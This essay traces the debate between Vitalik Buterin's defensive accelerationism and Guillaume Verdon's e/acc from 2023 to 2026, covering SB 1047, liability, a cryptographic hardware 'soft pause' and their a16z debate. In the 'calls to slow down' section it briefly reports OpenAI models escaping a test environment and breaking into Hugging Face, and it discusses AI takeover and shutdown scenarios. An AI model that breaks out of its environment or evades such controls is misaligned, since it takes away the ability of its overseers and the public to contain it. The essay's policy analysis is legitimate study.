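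The human paths did get more attention than in the founding notes. Verdon said that nobody has to leave their brain behind, and that biology is "totally underexplored", since a brilliant person's brain runs on about 20 watts while a leading AI model needs vastly more. He hoped AI would help people redesign their genes, perhaps to live on Mars, and called the result he wanted "symbiotic". Someone frightened by e/acc in 2022 might well find this version more attractive. But Verdon never adopted Buterin's condition that humans keep control during any such transition. He said that people can't stop these developments and can only avoid causing unnecessary suffering along the way.

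### How they spoke of opponents in 2026

*The AI Doc*, the documentary that Verdon praised as fairly balanced, opened at the Sundance film festival on 27 January 2026 (Silverstein, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*). It gave a good deal of time to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI also recommended it. Zvi Mowshowitz thought both camps liked it because it gave each what it most wanted. Verdon's praise therefore doesn't show that his views had moved closer to Bensinger's, but in 2023 it would have been surprising to hear him describe anything that let "doomers" make their case as fair.

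A few months later, Verdon and Andreessen both attacked a project by the other side in terms that would have fitted 2023. Plz Don't Kill Us was a month-long residency at Lighthaven for people who make short videos, and MIRI paid for part of it. When Aella, a writer and one of its organisers, announced that applications were open, Andreessen replied that the leaders of "AI doomerism" were running "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and that their followers were "young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". Verdon called such projects "psyop factories" and "evil". Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes both posts. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* dates Andreessen's to when applications first opened, a couple of weeks after his own firm finished an eight-week course for online creators. The residency ran through July 2026 and Aella was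 giving interviews about it in April, so the posts date from the spring, probably within weeks of Verdon's debate with Buterin.

The charge of propaganda was partly fair. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the residents' videos and never saw one that argued against taking extinction seriously, even though the organisers had told people they could post about anything. One resident accepted that the project technically amounted to manufacturing a grassroots movement. But the organisers admitted nearly 60 people with very different opinions, and many of the videos had nothing to do with AI. The word "evil" is hard to justify for such a project. Even Clarke, who would choose the accelerationists over the doomers if he had to, thought their cheerfulness about progress regardless of the consequences struck people as "unhinged".

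Verdon was warmer in the Manifold interview, at the same venue. He agreed with Hsu that most doomers mean well. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "a good person" who was too trusting to see that dishonest people might take over his company. He thought the quarrel had moved from thesis and antithesis to synthesis, and said he was ready to debate anyone. But he joked that he asks worried people if they have an anxiety disorder, and he said centralised power attracts a "parasitic class" that exploits other people's good intentions. Asked to give the doomers some credit, he said their vivid stories about human-level AI had inspired the current boom.

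The seeming new generosity of 2026 is mostly an argument that accelerationists were already using in 2023, which separates sincere followers from self-interested leaders. Andreessen made it that year in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", using the economists' old story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor when the shops were shut. *The Precautionary Empire*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, uses the same story against groups that want AI regulated. Andreessen's attack on the residency divided its supporters in the same way, but more crudely, and so did Verdon's remark that the problem was probably not the people at the party but their bosses.

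Verdon became more willing to argue in person. In 2023 he turned down Hendrycks and Patel, but in 2026 he debated Buterin and went to Lighthaven to talk to his opponents. He had more confidence by then. "And we won, right? At least for now", he told the interviewers, meaning that he had helped to prevent heavy regulation of AI. He also wanted to win converts, and said he could often persuade people who met him and found "this warm Canadian" instead of the villain they expected. His confidence and his wish to win converts explain the change better than d/acc does.

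### The calls to slow down

In mid-2026, people with far more influence over AI than Verdon began calling for its development to slow. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) traces the sequence. Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development in early June, and in late July Altman said that developers might have to brake voluntarily. OpenAI had revealed that some of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

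Elon Musk answered "Dario is right", and Altman also agreed. A few months earlier, Verdon had told Hsu he was glad Musk was in the race, preaching "straight up e/acc gospel" in his plans for SpaceX. Musk had asked for a pause in 2023, so his support for caution was not new. Still, his reply shows how exposed e/acc was to the change in mood. Amodei's stated reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of recent progress, neither of which had anything to do with a new label.

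Neither Verdon nor Andreessen seems to have joined these calls, and both had reason to see them as a threat. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to give them a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could discuss safety. To Verdon, who had warned against AI companies merging with the state, that would look like the start of what he feared most. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* describes a more ordinary objection, a lawsuit by four paying users who claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together.

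Verdon opposed a pause mainly because he expected countries to cheat. He told the interviewers that even if China and America signed an agreement, both would secretly carry on because there was too much to gain. He detested comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which he thought could only destroy, while intelligence creates order. He also believed that a pause would require control over "every ounce of compute" and everyone building a computer in a basement. A permanent ban on all advanced AI would require that, but a temporary limit on the largest systems would be much easier to police, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

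His allies at Andreessen's firm, a16z, took the same side. Eddy Lazzarin of a16z hosted the debate between Verdon and Buterin. The firm's page for the debate, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also lists a conversation between Lazzarin and Theo Jaffee called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The firm gave Buterin a platform without committing itself to his caution.

The clearest attempt to join accelerationism to a slowdown came from outside e/acc's leadership. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The subtitle adapts a military saying, which means that careful movements finish a task sooner than hurried ones. Buterin had asked accelerationists to care about direction as well as speed, but Rao promised them more speed in return for patience, so an accelerationist could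 accept his slogan without accepting d/acc.

Some of the resistance became more personal that autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that the main strategy for stopping people from turning against fast AI was to attack anyone connected with AI safety, above all effective altruists. He opposes the people he was describing, and he did not name Verdon or Andreessen. But e/acc began in 2022 by mocking effective altruism, which was still the main target four years later.

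## How the arguments for defensive accelerationism changed, 2023–2026

Verdon's opinions on AI changed little after 2023, but Buterin's proposals became more concrete, and some became much stricter. Buterin's 2023 essay gave accelerationists a list of things to build and only vaguely asked them to avoid risky forms of superintelligence. By January 2025 he was describing a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. He published both under the name d/acc, so an e/acc supporter who liked the 2023 essay could have opposed what he later published under the same label.

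### Buterin's doubts in 2024

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, published in July 2024, Buterin said he had become slightly less worried about AI. They probably recorded it that spring, since he compared the AI of that March with the AI of a year earlier. He lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI from around 10% to 8% or 9%, mainly because progress over the past year had felt slower than the leap from 2022 to 2023. He also wondered if engineers at the big companies were being more careful because they had started to take AI risk seriously, though he wasn't convinced.

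Buterin's preferred rule would exempt any AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. People value open models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own purposes and know that no company will withdraw it. Buterin argued that only models small enough to run at home have these advantages, so a law could leave those models alone and cover only the largest systems. He thought this would "convert some people", but not e/acc companies building the most advanced AI, which would want their own products exempted too.

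He did not want strong rules yet, because he thought a government that acted too early would have "cried wolf" and made enemies. He liked the British government's approach of learning how to test models first so that it could act sensibly at a critical moment, but he admitted that nobody knew whether there would be a clear warning before it was too late.

Buterin also made the accelerationists' best argument against a pause. He said that enforcing one would probably take "a very high level of things that we would call global government", because anyone who stopped just short of a deadly superintelligence could make trillions of dollars, or perhaps take over the world. Once those powers existed, people would fight to control them. They might start by banning a small amount of research on superintelligence, move on to genetic engineering that makes people smarter, which Buterin supports, and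 finish by forcing the whole world to stop growing. He thought nuclear inspections had avoided this because, though intrusive, they covered only nuclear weapons, and he could not name a similar limit for AI.

He also saw that accelerationists might misuse his label by carrying on as before and claiming that theirs was the defensive version of the technology. He had seen this happen at Ethereum, where people responded to his blog posts with "10% change of behaviour" and 90% redescription of what they were already doing. He concluded that a good idea needs "teeth", applied by people who care about the goal, but he didn't say in the interview what d/acc's teeth would be.

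### California's SB 1047

That summer, people in both camps had to say whether they would accept a specific law, California's SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on the computing power to train a model, or at least $10 million on adapting such a model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which covers the bill's nearly final form, these developers would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it, test their models and pay for a yearly audit. The plan would have had to address "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model caused such harm, the state could have fined it 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation, on top of damages.

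Mowshowitz supported the bill and called it the best "light-touch" law anyone was likely to get. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed it, said the August amendments had only reduced the bill from "nuking silicon valley thrice" to doing so twice, and blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires". OpenAI also opposed the bill, saying the federal government should regulate AI. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Garry Tan and others suggested that Anthropic's customers would notice how decelerationist the company was. When Elon Musk supported the bill, Verdon and a partner at Andreessen's firm suggested that he wanted to hurt California, which he was leaving.

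Buterin replied to Musk on 27 August. On a "charitable read", he wrote, the bill's medium-term goal was to make safety testing compulsory, according to CoinGape's *Elon Musk Advocates for Controversial AI Bill, Counters OpenAI & Google*. U.Today's *Elon Musk Joins Vitalik Buterin in Crucial AI Development* (2024) adds that he liked the "critical harm" category and understood the aim to be stopping developers from releasing a model if they found "world-threatening" abilities in it. He also worried that officials might use the law against open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though the two outlets disagree about how strongly. Supporters of the bill later counted him among the people who had praised it, which is roughly fair, though his praise was cautious.

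Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

The fight over the bill is one of the better tests of whether a middle position existed, because people who took one had something to lose. Verdon and Tan stayed with their side. The clearest exception was Aidan McLau, who ran a small AI company and described himself as an accelerationist and a libertarian. He said he was "coming out of the closet" in support of the bill, and compared it to requiring seat belts so that nobody bans cars. This is close to what Buterin hoped to hear from accelerationists, but McLau didn't mention d/acc. His stated reasons were that the bill was mild and that companies able to spend $100 million could afford an audit.

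### "An e/acc, but decentralized"

On 5 January 2025 Buterin published *d/acc: one year later*, which explained d/acc by describing what happens if someone drops one of its parts. Without acceleration, people would try to hold technology back. Buterin thought this could work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but that it gives up enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats most. Without decentralisation, people would rely on a central authority to keep everyone safe, and he warned that this authority is often the source of the danger.

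The third case concerned e/acc. Someone who drops the defensive part would "be an e/acc, but decentralized", and Buterin complained that plenty of people did this, including some who called themselves d/acc and listed their focus as "OFFENSE". He argued that spreading power widely might prevent a dictatorship by the group they feared, but that if attacking stays easier than defending, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge for good. Spreading power also does nothing, in his view, to stop AIs from pushing aside humanity as a whole.

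In 2023, Buterin told e/acc readers that d/acc was a subspecies of their movement. He didn't withdraw that claim, but he later described the accelerationists he thought were wrong, and the description fits Verdon's position quite well.

Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from the AI safety camp, which argued that defences may come too late, an objection he had already discussed with Wiblin. If human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three after that, these critics argued, somebody would also have to "slow down the bad". Buterin responded by asking which regulations he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

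He first explained why he was wary of regulation. He had come to disagree with the claim that SB 1047 threatened open source, since he thought even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the bill's cost threshold. He objected that the bill fitted the AI of 2024 too closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a very good model for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 used more of their computing power to answer questions and less for training. A threshold based on training cost could miss both. He also thought a disaster was most likely to come from a military, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from regulation.

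### Who should pay when AI causes harm

Buterin's first proposal was to make people legally liable for damage AI causes. He preferred to start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who could lose a lot of money would want AI that follows their intentions closely, which would give developers a reason to build what he called "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than independent artificial beings. Making users liable would also give companies less reason to close their models or spy on customers.

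Many users held liable for a catastrophe could never pay for it. Buterin replied that developers' typical customers do have money to lose and would demand safe products, but he accepted that this was not enough. He was willing to make deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it, liable too. He acknowledged that both kinds of liability work less well for open-source models, but thought the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. As a general principle, he wanted the law to require companies that keep control of what they build to use some of that control for the public's benefit.

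He also suggested making the owners of hijacked equipment liable. For example, if an AI broke into a power company's computers and used them in an attack, the company could be liable for having left them insecure, which would give it a reason to buy better security beforehand. This partly answers Nielsen's complaint that the most useful defensive technologies pay badly, since liability would create paying customers for some of them.

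An e/acc supporter could accept much of this. Nobody would need a licence to train a model, and Buterin pointed out that libertarian-leaning economists often favour liability over detailed rules. But liability only deters people who expect a court to reach them. It does little to restrain a military or a developer who thinks winning the race is worth any later lawsuit, or to prevent a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

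### How the soft pause would work

Buterin's second proposal would apply if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He wanted the world to be able to reduce its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years "at a critical period". He called the hardware version a "soft-pause", and thought a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, but gave no evidence for that figure. In the earlier interview he had mentioned how quickly scientists produced Covid vaccines. That is a good example of a speed-up in one field, but research on controlling a superintelligence could be much harder to speed up.

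He described a simple form, in which governments require owners to register AI hardware and verify where it is, and a more advanced one that uses cryptography:

- Manufacturers put a secure chip in every new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware.
- Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, which works like a password that only its owner can produce. At least one of the three has no military ties.
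- The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
- The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can authorise one data centre without authorising them all.

If any one of the three bodies refused to sign, industrial AI hardware everywhere would stop within about a week. Consumer devices would keep working, so he aimed to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% rather than 100%. He thought the nuisance of going online for a signature each week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He argued that a cut of this size could decide a fast-moving contest between humans and a runaway AI.

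Buterin proposed the all-or-nothing rule to address the problem with militaries. If a government could order some data centres to close, it would soon find reasons to leave its own open. With shared signatures, keeping its own open would also let its rivals continue. Buterin contrasted this with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to gain a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin wrote that if the world had to limit anyone, it should limit everyone equally.

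He called both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He estimated that a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. A pause would therefore only give people time to secure computers, prepare for engineered diseases and protect against manipulation. The pause would also take years to become effective, because older hardware without the chip would keep running until its owners replaced it.

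### Why an accelerationist would reject it

Buterin's design addresses some common objections. Verdon feared that a government would ban AI chips for everyone else and keep its own, which shared signatures make very hard. He also said a pause would require control over everyone building a computer in a basement, but Buterin's pause would not apply to them.

The power of the three signatories remains a problem. Any one of them could halt the whole industry for reasons unrelated to safety, and e/acc's founders distrust international bodies at least as much as national governments. If, to use invented numbers, each body had a one in a thousand chance in any week of failing to sign because of a strike, a hack or a diplomatic quarrel, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 14%. The bodies could fix most failures quickly, but investors would still have to plan for them. Buterin's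 claim that merely having the switch "would cause little harm to developers" is therefore too confident.

Buterin had also raised the deeper objection himself the year before, when he warned that people would seize any mechanism powerful enough to pause AI. His cryptography stops someone from using the mechanism selectively, but a coalition that dislikes growth could still use it on everybody. An accelerationist could reasonably say that Buterin's 2024 argument against a pause was better than his 2025 proposal for one. His best reply would be that the scheme covers one narrow type of hardware, much as nuclear inspections cover one type of weapon, so he had found at least part of the boundary he had been missing.

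The soft pause made d/acc hard for an e/acc supporter to adopt in full. In 2023, supporters could follow Buterin's advice by choosing a different project, but accepting the pause would mean helping to build the kind of central switch that had driven Bayeslord to start the movement. Buterin proposed the pause only if liability proved too weak, however, so they could still call themselves d/acc and say that this condition had not been met.

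### Defence in the "AI 2027" scenario

Six months later, Buterin was arguing with the AI safety camp. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next five years. It predicts superhuman AI by 2027 and, by 2030, either a utopia or the death of everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin granted most of the story's technological predictions but disputed its ending.

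In the story, even the world that is about to end can cure cancer and ageing and upload minds by 2029. Buterin found it inconsistent that such a world would be helpless against an engineered disease. He asked what would happen if, "instead of just one side getting AI superpowers, both sides do". He argued that biological attack, hacking and mass persuasion were each "far from a slam-dunk" (section headings in Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Kokotajlo had copied the whole essay to LessWrong the next day to comment on it.

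Layered defences could stop an ordinary pandemic, but the worst case would need every layer to work very well and be ready beforehand. In the 2024 interview, Buterin imagined a disease that kills 45% of the people it infects, with each infected person passing it to 18 others. He thought clean indoor air might reduce 18 to nine or fewer. From nine, masks, tests and vaccines would have to remove about 89% of the remaining transmission to bring the number below one and stop the outbreak. In his January 2025 essay, he imagined a milder outbreak that ends because 60% of people take simple precautions. Even if those people neither caught nor spread the disease, this would only work if clean air had already brought the number below 2.5.

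Readers from the AI safety camp replied that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any on Buterin's list. His answer also seems to assume that the defenders' AI would not fall too far behind the attacker's, which he had doubted in 2023. The answer is more convincing for protection that works without clever AI, such as air filters, than for a contest between hackers.

The essay was much more welcome to accelerationists than the soft pause, because an influential person who took the risk of extinction seriously was now arguing that extinction was far from certain even if superhuman AI came. So d/acc did not move steadily towards the AI safety camp. Buterin added strong precautions in January and defended the odds of survival in July. Both positions follow from his belief that the outcome depends on how well people prepare.

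### "Undifferentiated acceleration"

In February 2026 Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, suggested that Buterin "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Buterin took the suggestion as a compliment but rejected the phrase. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he thought it meant doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, and the main difference would be who ended up at the top. MEXC, a crypto exchange that reposts news, quotes his alternative as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

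He gave two aims. People should keep their freedom and power, whether the threat comes from AIs or from other humans, and the world should not blow up. His proposals were all things to build:

- tools for using AI privately, including on one's own computer
- payments, deposits and ways to settle disputes between AI agents, so that cooperation between them doesn't require one company to own them all
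- personal AI that checks software and transactions before its owner approves them
- AI that helps people take part in prediction markets and collective decisions that would otherwise need too much of their attention

Erdscribe's summary includes neither liability nor the pause. Buterin was describing what Ethereum could contribute, so the omission doesn't mean he had dropped them. But an accelerationist who first encountered d/acc through this post would have found it much easier to like than the essay from a year earlier.

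Buterin's disagreement with e/acc was now mostly about how independent AI should be. On 19 February he replied "Bro, this is wrong" to a developer called Sigil who had announced an autonomous agent, ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning that an AI does more before a person sees the result and corrects it. He said that in the short term this produced "slop" and failed to solve people's problems. Verdon accepted a future that includes machines without any tie to humans, so the two disagreed about where technology should end up as well as how it should get there.

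That May, a16z posted *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation about keeping people in control and about "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away freedom. The firm evidently did not regard Buterin as an enemy after his soft pause proposal. It had fought SB 1047 hard, so it probably hosted him because of the parts of d/acc that concern building and his standing in crypto, in which it is a large investor.

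### Whether others followed him

Few other users of the label seem to have taken up the stricter proposals. The d/acc day at Devcon was held in November 2024, two months before the essay. Its organisers listed the themes as crypto security, public knowledge, biodefence, brain technology and longevity, decentralised AI and physical resilience. None of the themes was AI regulation. Buterin spoke on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. The hosts of the podcast In The Clouds called the January 2025 essay "groundbreaking", but their list of subjects includes neither liability nor a pause.

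Def/acc had even less reason to follow Buterin. It began before he had proposed either measure, and founders joined to start companies, so they could share his aims without having any opinion about international signatures. The two proposals would also affect def/acc companies differently. A company selling computer security would gain customers if the owners of hacked equipment became liable. A company training its own large models on rented chips would have to stop during a soft pause, even if it was using the models to design vaccines, because the signature requirement has no exceptions.

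The case that these proposals narrowed d/acc's appeal therefore rests mainly on what they would have required of people. It is hard to find an e/acc supporter who publicly gave up d/acc because of the pause, but few had clearly adopted it. Buterin's criticism of decentralised e/acc probably made it harder to use both labels, at least for people who read him closely.

The opposite reading, that someone could adopt a pro-technology label and still propose strong precautions, is true of Buterin himself. He kept praising growth and speaking at builders' conferences, and he kept his audience and his access to a16z after suggesting a switch to pause the world's AI chips. But he was famous and rich before he wrote about AI, so he could risk holding an unpopular opinion. A founder who needed money from accelerationist investors could not assume the same treatment, especially after seeing how those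 investors responded to Anthropic's lukewarm letter on SB 1047.

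## The 2026 debate between Buterin and Verdon

On 25 March 2026, a16z's crypto podcast published *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 98-minute debate between Buterin and Verdon. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z's crypto arm, and Shaw Walters, whose company Eliza Labs makes software for building AI agents, also took part. Verdon had turned down at least two challengers in 2023, so this was a rare chance to hear him answer the author of d/acc.

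Press accounts of the debate include few direct quotations, and the specific remarks they report are Buterin's. Verdon's position that year is clearer from his other statements, especially his interview with Hsu a few months later, after he had time to think over what Buterin had told him.

### How the hosts framed it

a16z's producers summarised e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as accelerating carefully or risking a loss of control. On that summary the two differ mainly over speed and caution. Buterin had always put direction first, and in *My techno-optimism* he wrote that "not just magnitude but also direction matters".

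That essay also began with three drawings, while the podcast had only two positions. Buterin drew the accelerationist's road, his own forked road, and the anti-technology view, in which safety lies behind the traveller and dystopia ahead. Nobody in the debate spoke for the anti-technology view or for the AI safety camp. That camp fits none of the drawings well, because many of its members like most technology and would halt only the development of superintelligence.

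Buterin's d/acc is a middle position in a debate that includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it is the cautious extreme when he debates only Verdon. A listener who hears only the two of them could conclude that reasonable views range from going fast to going slightly slower.

The host had reasons to prefer this framing. Andreessen had endorsed e/acc, and Lazzarin had argued against an AI pause. The firm also invests in cryptocurrencies and, according to its legal notice, does so "in its own financial interest". More than 14 minutes of the debate went to crypto as a "trust layer" between humans and AI, and about eight to whether AI should be slowed. The guests had interests too. Verdon sells AI hardware, Walters builds agents, and Buterin is the best-known figure in Ethereum, so a long halt to AI would have cost at least two of the four a lot of business.

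### The argument from thermodynamics

The first topic was thermodynamics. Together with the part on entropy and civilisation that followed, it took up more than a fifth of the episode. Verdon had based e/acc on thermodynamics in 2022, and it was still a main subject of his interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded soon after Forbes revealed his identity.

The physics is sound, but it supports less than e/acc's argument requires. The relevant result is a theorem that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process produces entropy σ, measured in natural units, it is e^σ times as likely as its exact reverse, which is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. That factor is about 22,000 for σ = 10 and about 485 million for σ = 20.

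However, the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how likely each is to run backwards. Suppose future A produces 10 units of entropy and future B produces 20, but B's reverse is a million times less likely than A's. Then B is about 45 times less likely than A, even though it produces twice the entropy. So the theorem alone doesn't show that the universe favours whichever civilisation burns the most energy. Verdon would need a further argument about which futures are easy to reach, and that depends on things such as laws, institutions and what people choose to build.

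Readers on LessWrong had found a stranger problem after Verdon's earlier debate with Connor Leahy. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space could drop into a lower-energy state, which would destroy everything in its path and dissipate a huge amount of free energy. A commenter in *You heard it, e/acc isn’t about maximizing entropy [no shit?!]* thought it was fair to ask whether e/acc should favor this, because the exponent in Crooks's theorem has no "correction terms to add in reasonable exceptions for edge cases". The discussion also included a more charitable reading, that Verdon had spoken imprecisely and meant the *rate* of free energy dissipation.

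The friendlier reading does not resolve Buterin's worry. A dictator who runs a million data centres to watch his subjects dissipates as much energy as a free society that runs the same data centres to cure diseases, so Buterin could accept everything Verdon says about physics and still ask which kind of society people will get.

### Whether anyone can steer

The producers framed the central question as "Can acceleration be steered, or is that beyond our control?" If it can't be steered, Buterin's advice to builders is well-meant but won't work.

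Verdon's confidence rests mostly on markets. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post from the movement's early period, thought the main difference between the two sides was belief in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". People who believe this expect firms with useful AI to beat firms with harmful AI, so they see little need for anyone to choose a direction for the technology. Buterin thinks the pursuit of profit will often lead it in a bad direction.

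*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a BitcoinEthereumNews article about the debate, attributes to Verdon the related claim that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation or technical design can concentrate it. The article is based on a report by the crypto outlet ChainCatcher and quotes neither man. Much of it restates positions they had held for years, but the claim fairly represents what Verdon has said elsewhere.

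This is an empirical claim, and the evidence is mixed. BitcoinEthereumNews gives the example of the internet, which spread information widely at first, but then a handful of platforms became its gatekeepers. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford, so faster progress could easily widen the gap. Verdon ranked that danger first when he spoke to Hsu.

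Verdon's career also counts against the view that nobody can steer technology. He took credit for helping to prevent heavy regulation of AI in America, an effort that would have been pointless if physics had already settled the outcome. He could reply that laws can slow technology but can't redirect it, because work banned in one country moves to another. That is a reasonable point about bans, but it has much less force against the tools Buterin prefers, such as subsidies, liability and persuading talented people to work on something else, since these add new work without forbidding the old.

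### Open source and who owns the machines

Buterin and Verdon spent 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and "local intelligence", meaning AI that people run on their own machines. Their views were closest on these topics. Both want people to own the AI they rely on, and both are wary of a few companies renting it out.

Buterin and Verdon disagree about what ownership includes. Verdon's proposed right to computing power implies that nobody else can switch off the owner's machine, while Buterin's soft pause would switch off data centres but spare consumer devices. They could therefore agree about laptops while still disagreeing about data centres. The difference matters because consumer devices are less powerful. If laptops trail supercomputers by five years, as Buterin estimates, and computing power doubles every year, a laptop has about a thirtieth of the power of a current supercomputer.

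Local AI would still protect people's privacy at that level, and might be enough to check a contract or spot a scam, but it would be a poor defence against an opponent with the newest systems. Verdon proposes making powerful hardware cheaper, which is also his company's business. That is compatible with d/acc so long as defenders benefit more than attackers.

Buterin also acknowledges a drawback of openness that accelerationists seldom mention. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he noted in a post the month before the debate that open models are vulnerable to attack because anyone can study them to find inputs that fool them. He proposed running models locally and using cryptographic proofs to check their behaviour. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not that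 the answer is good.

The debate about crypto raises similar doubts. BitcoinEthereumNews lists several things Buterin hopes blockchains could do for AI, including identity systems that no single authority controls, audits of AI decisions that keep the model secret, and shared votes on how organisations use AI. It says accelerationists object that blockchain votes can take weeks to reach a quorum, while AI changes in weeks or months. They also object that votes usually depend on how many tokens someone holds, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the body that is supposed to restrain it, and that none of these uses would change who makes the chips.

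These are good objections. The one about bought votes is the most serious, because it means that rich people could buy influence over a system meant to defend against concentrated wealth. But the objections apply to only one of Buterin's four areas. Clean air and vaccines don't require anyone to hold a token, and a podcast about crypto was unlikely to spend much time on them.

### Four years or eight

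Coinlive, passing on a post by the crypto outlet PANews, reports that Buterin does not oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He reportedly said that a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable.

He also said he wanted the time because computing power alone can't speed up ways of developing AI that involve people and respect their circumstances. He pointed out that some people build advanced technology in the same city where others are homeless, and called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" typical of American society. The argument depends on that imbalance, since delay helps only because some kinds of preparation take calendar time. If AI sped up everything equally, including laws, institutions and vaccine factories, a society would be as ready for AGI after four years as after eight.

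A rough calculation shows why someone could accept a four-year delay to AGI but refuse a four-hundred-year one. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would immediately stop all of those deaths, which is the assumption most favourable to accelerationists, a four-year delay would lead to around 240 million deaths, or 3% of the people now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about three percentage points. In 2024 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8% or 9%, so if he meant extinction, four years of preparation would have to remove about a third of that risk. That is a large reduction, but a realistic AGI would save far fewer lives at first, so the reduction needed would be smaller. A four-hundred-year delay can't be justified this way, because everyone now alive would die before it ended.

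Verdon would reject the calculation because he doesn't think a system with no interest in preserving itself is likely to kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't expect waiting to lower it by three percentage points. Much of the disagreement about slowing down therefore depends on how high each man thinks the risk is, and the remarks reported from the debate don't include an estimate from either of them.

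Buterin and Verdon were closer on whether a delay is possible than their labels imply. Buterin questioned whether humanity has the ability to choose the eight-year path, and Verdon told Hsu that America and China would both cheat on any agreement. But Buterin treats the difficulty as something to work on, and the soft pause was his attempt to give humanity that ability, while Verdon treats it as a reason to stop asking for a delay. The soft pause would last two years at most, so Buterin was now saying he would welcome a longer delay than it was designed to provide.

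He said so early, on a podcast hosted by accelerationists. By September, Amodei and Altman were both backing a slower pace, so an eight-year timeline would have sounded less like a concession to doomers.

### Agents and artificial life

The longest stretch of the debate, more than 18 minutes, dealt with autonomous agents and artificial life. Buterin's position could look inconsistent. In February he had criticised an autonomous agent for leaving humans too little chance to correct it, yet Ethereum was adding support for agents. Coinspeaker reports that a new standard, ERC-8004, had just gone live on the network. The Ethereum Foundation wrote it with Google, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the wallet maker MetaMask. It specifies how AI agents can find and review one another, request and pay for jobs, and check the work.

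His criticism fits with this work if the security deposits he wants agents to post keep them accountable. An agent that cheats loses its deposit, so somebody has an incentive to make sure it behaves. But a deposit deters only small crimes. If an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating and has an even chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and no deposit would cover an attack on a power grid.

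Buterin's proposal for legal liability starts with users, so it also has a gap, since an agent that pays its own bills and answers to nobody has no user. Verdon accepts a future with such agents, which would undo part of d/acc. This is their clearest disagreement, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI develops, because these agents would still alarm Buterin if they arrived slowly, after eight careful years.

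### Old agreement or new

Buterin and Verdon agreed on open source and concentrated power, but probably not because d/acc had pulled e/acc towards its position. In texts that predate Buterin's essay, e/acc's founders had already opposed top-down control and mass surveillance. Buterin could write to e/acc readers as he did because they already shared his fear of such control.

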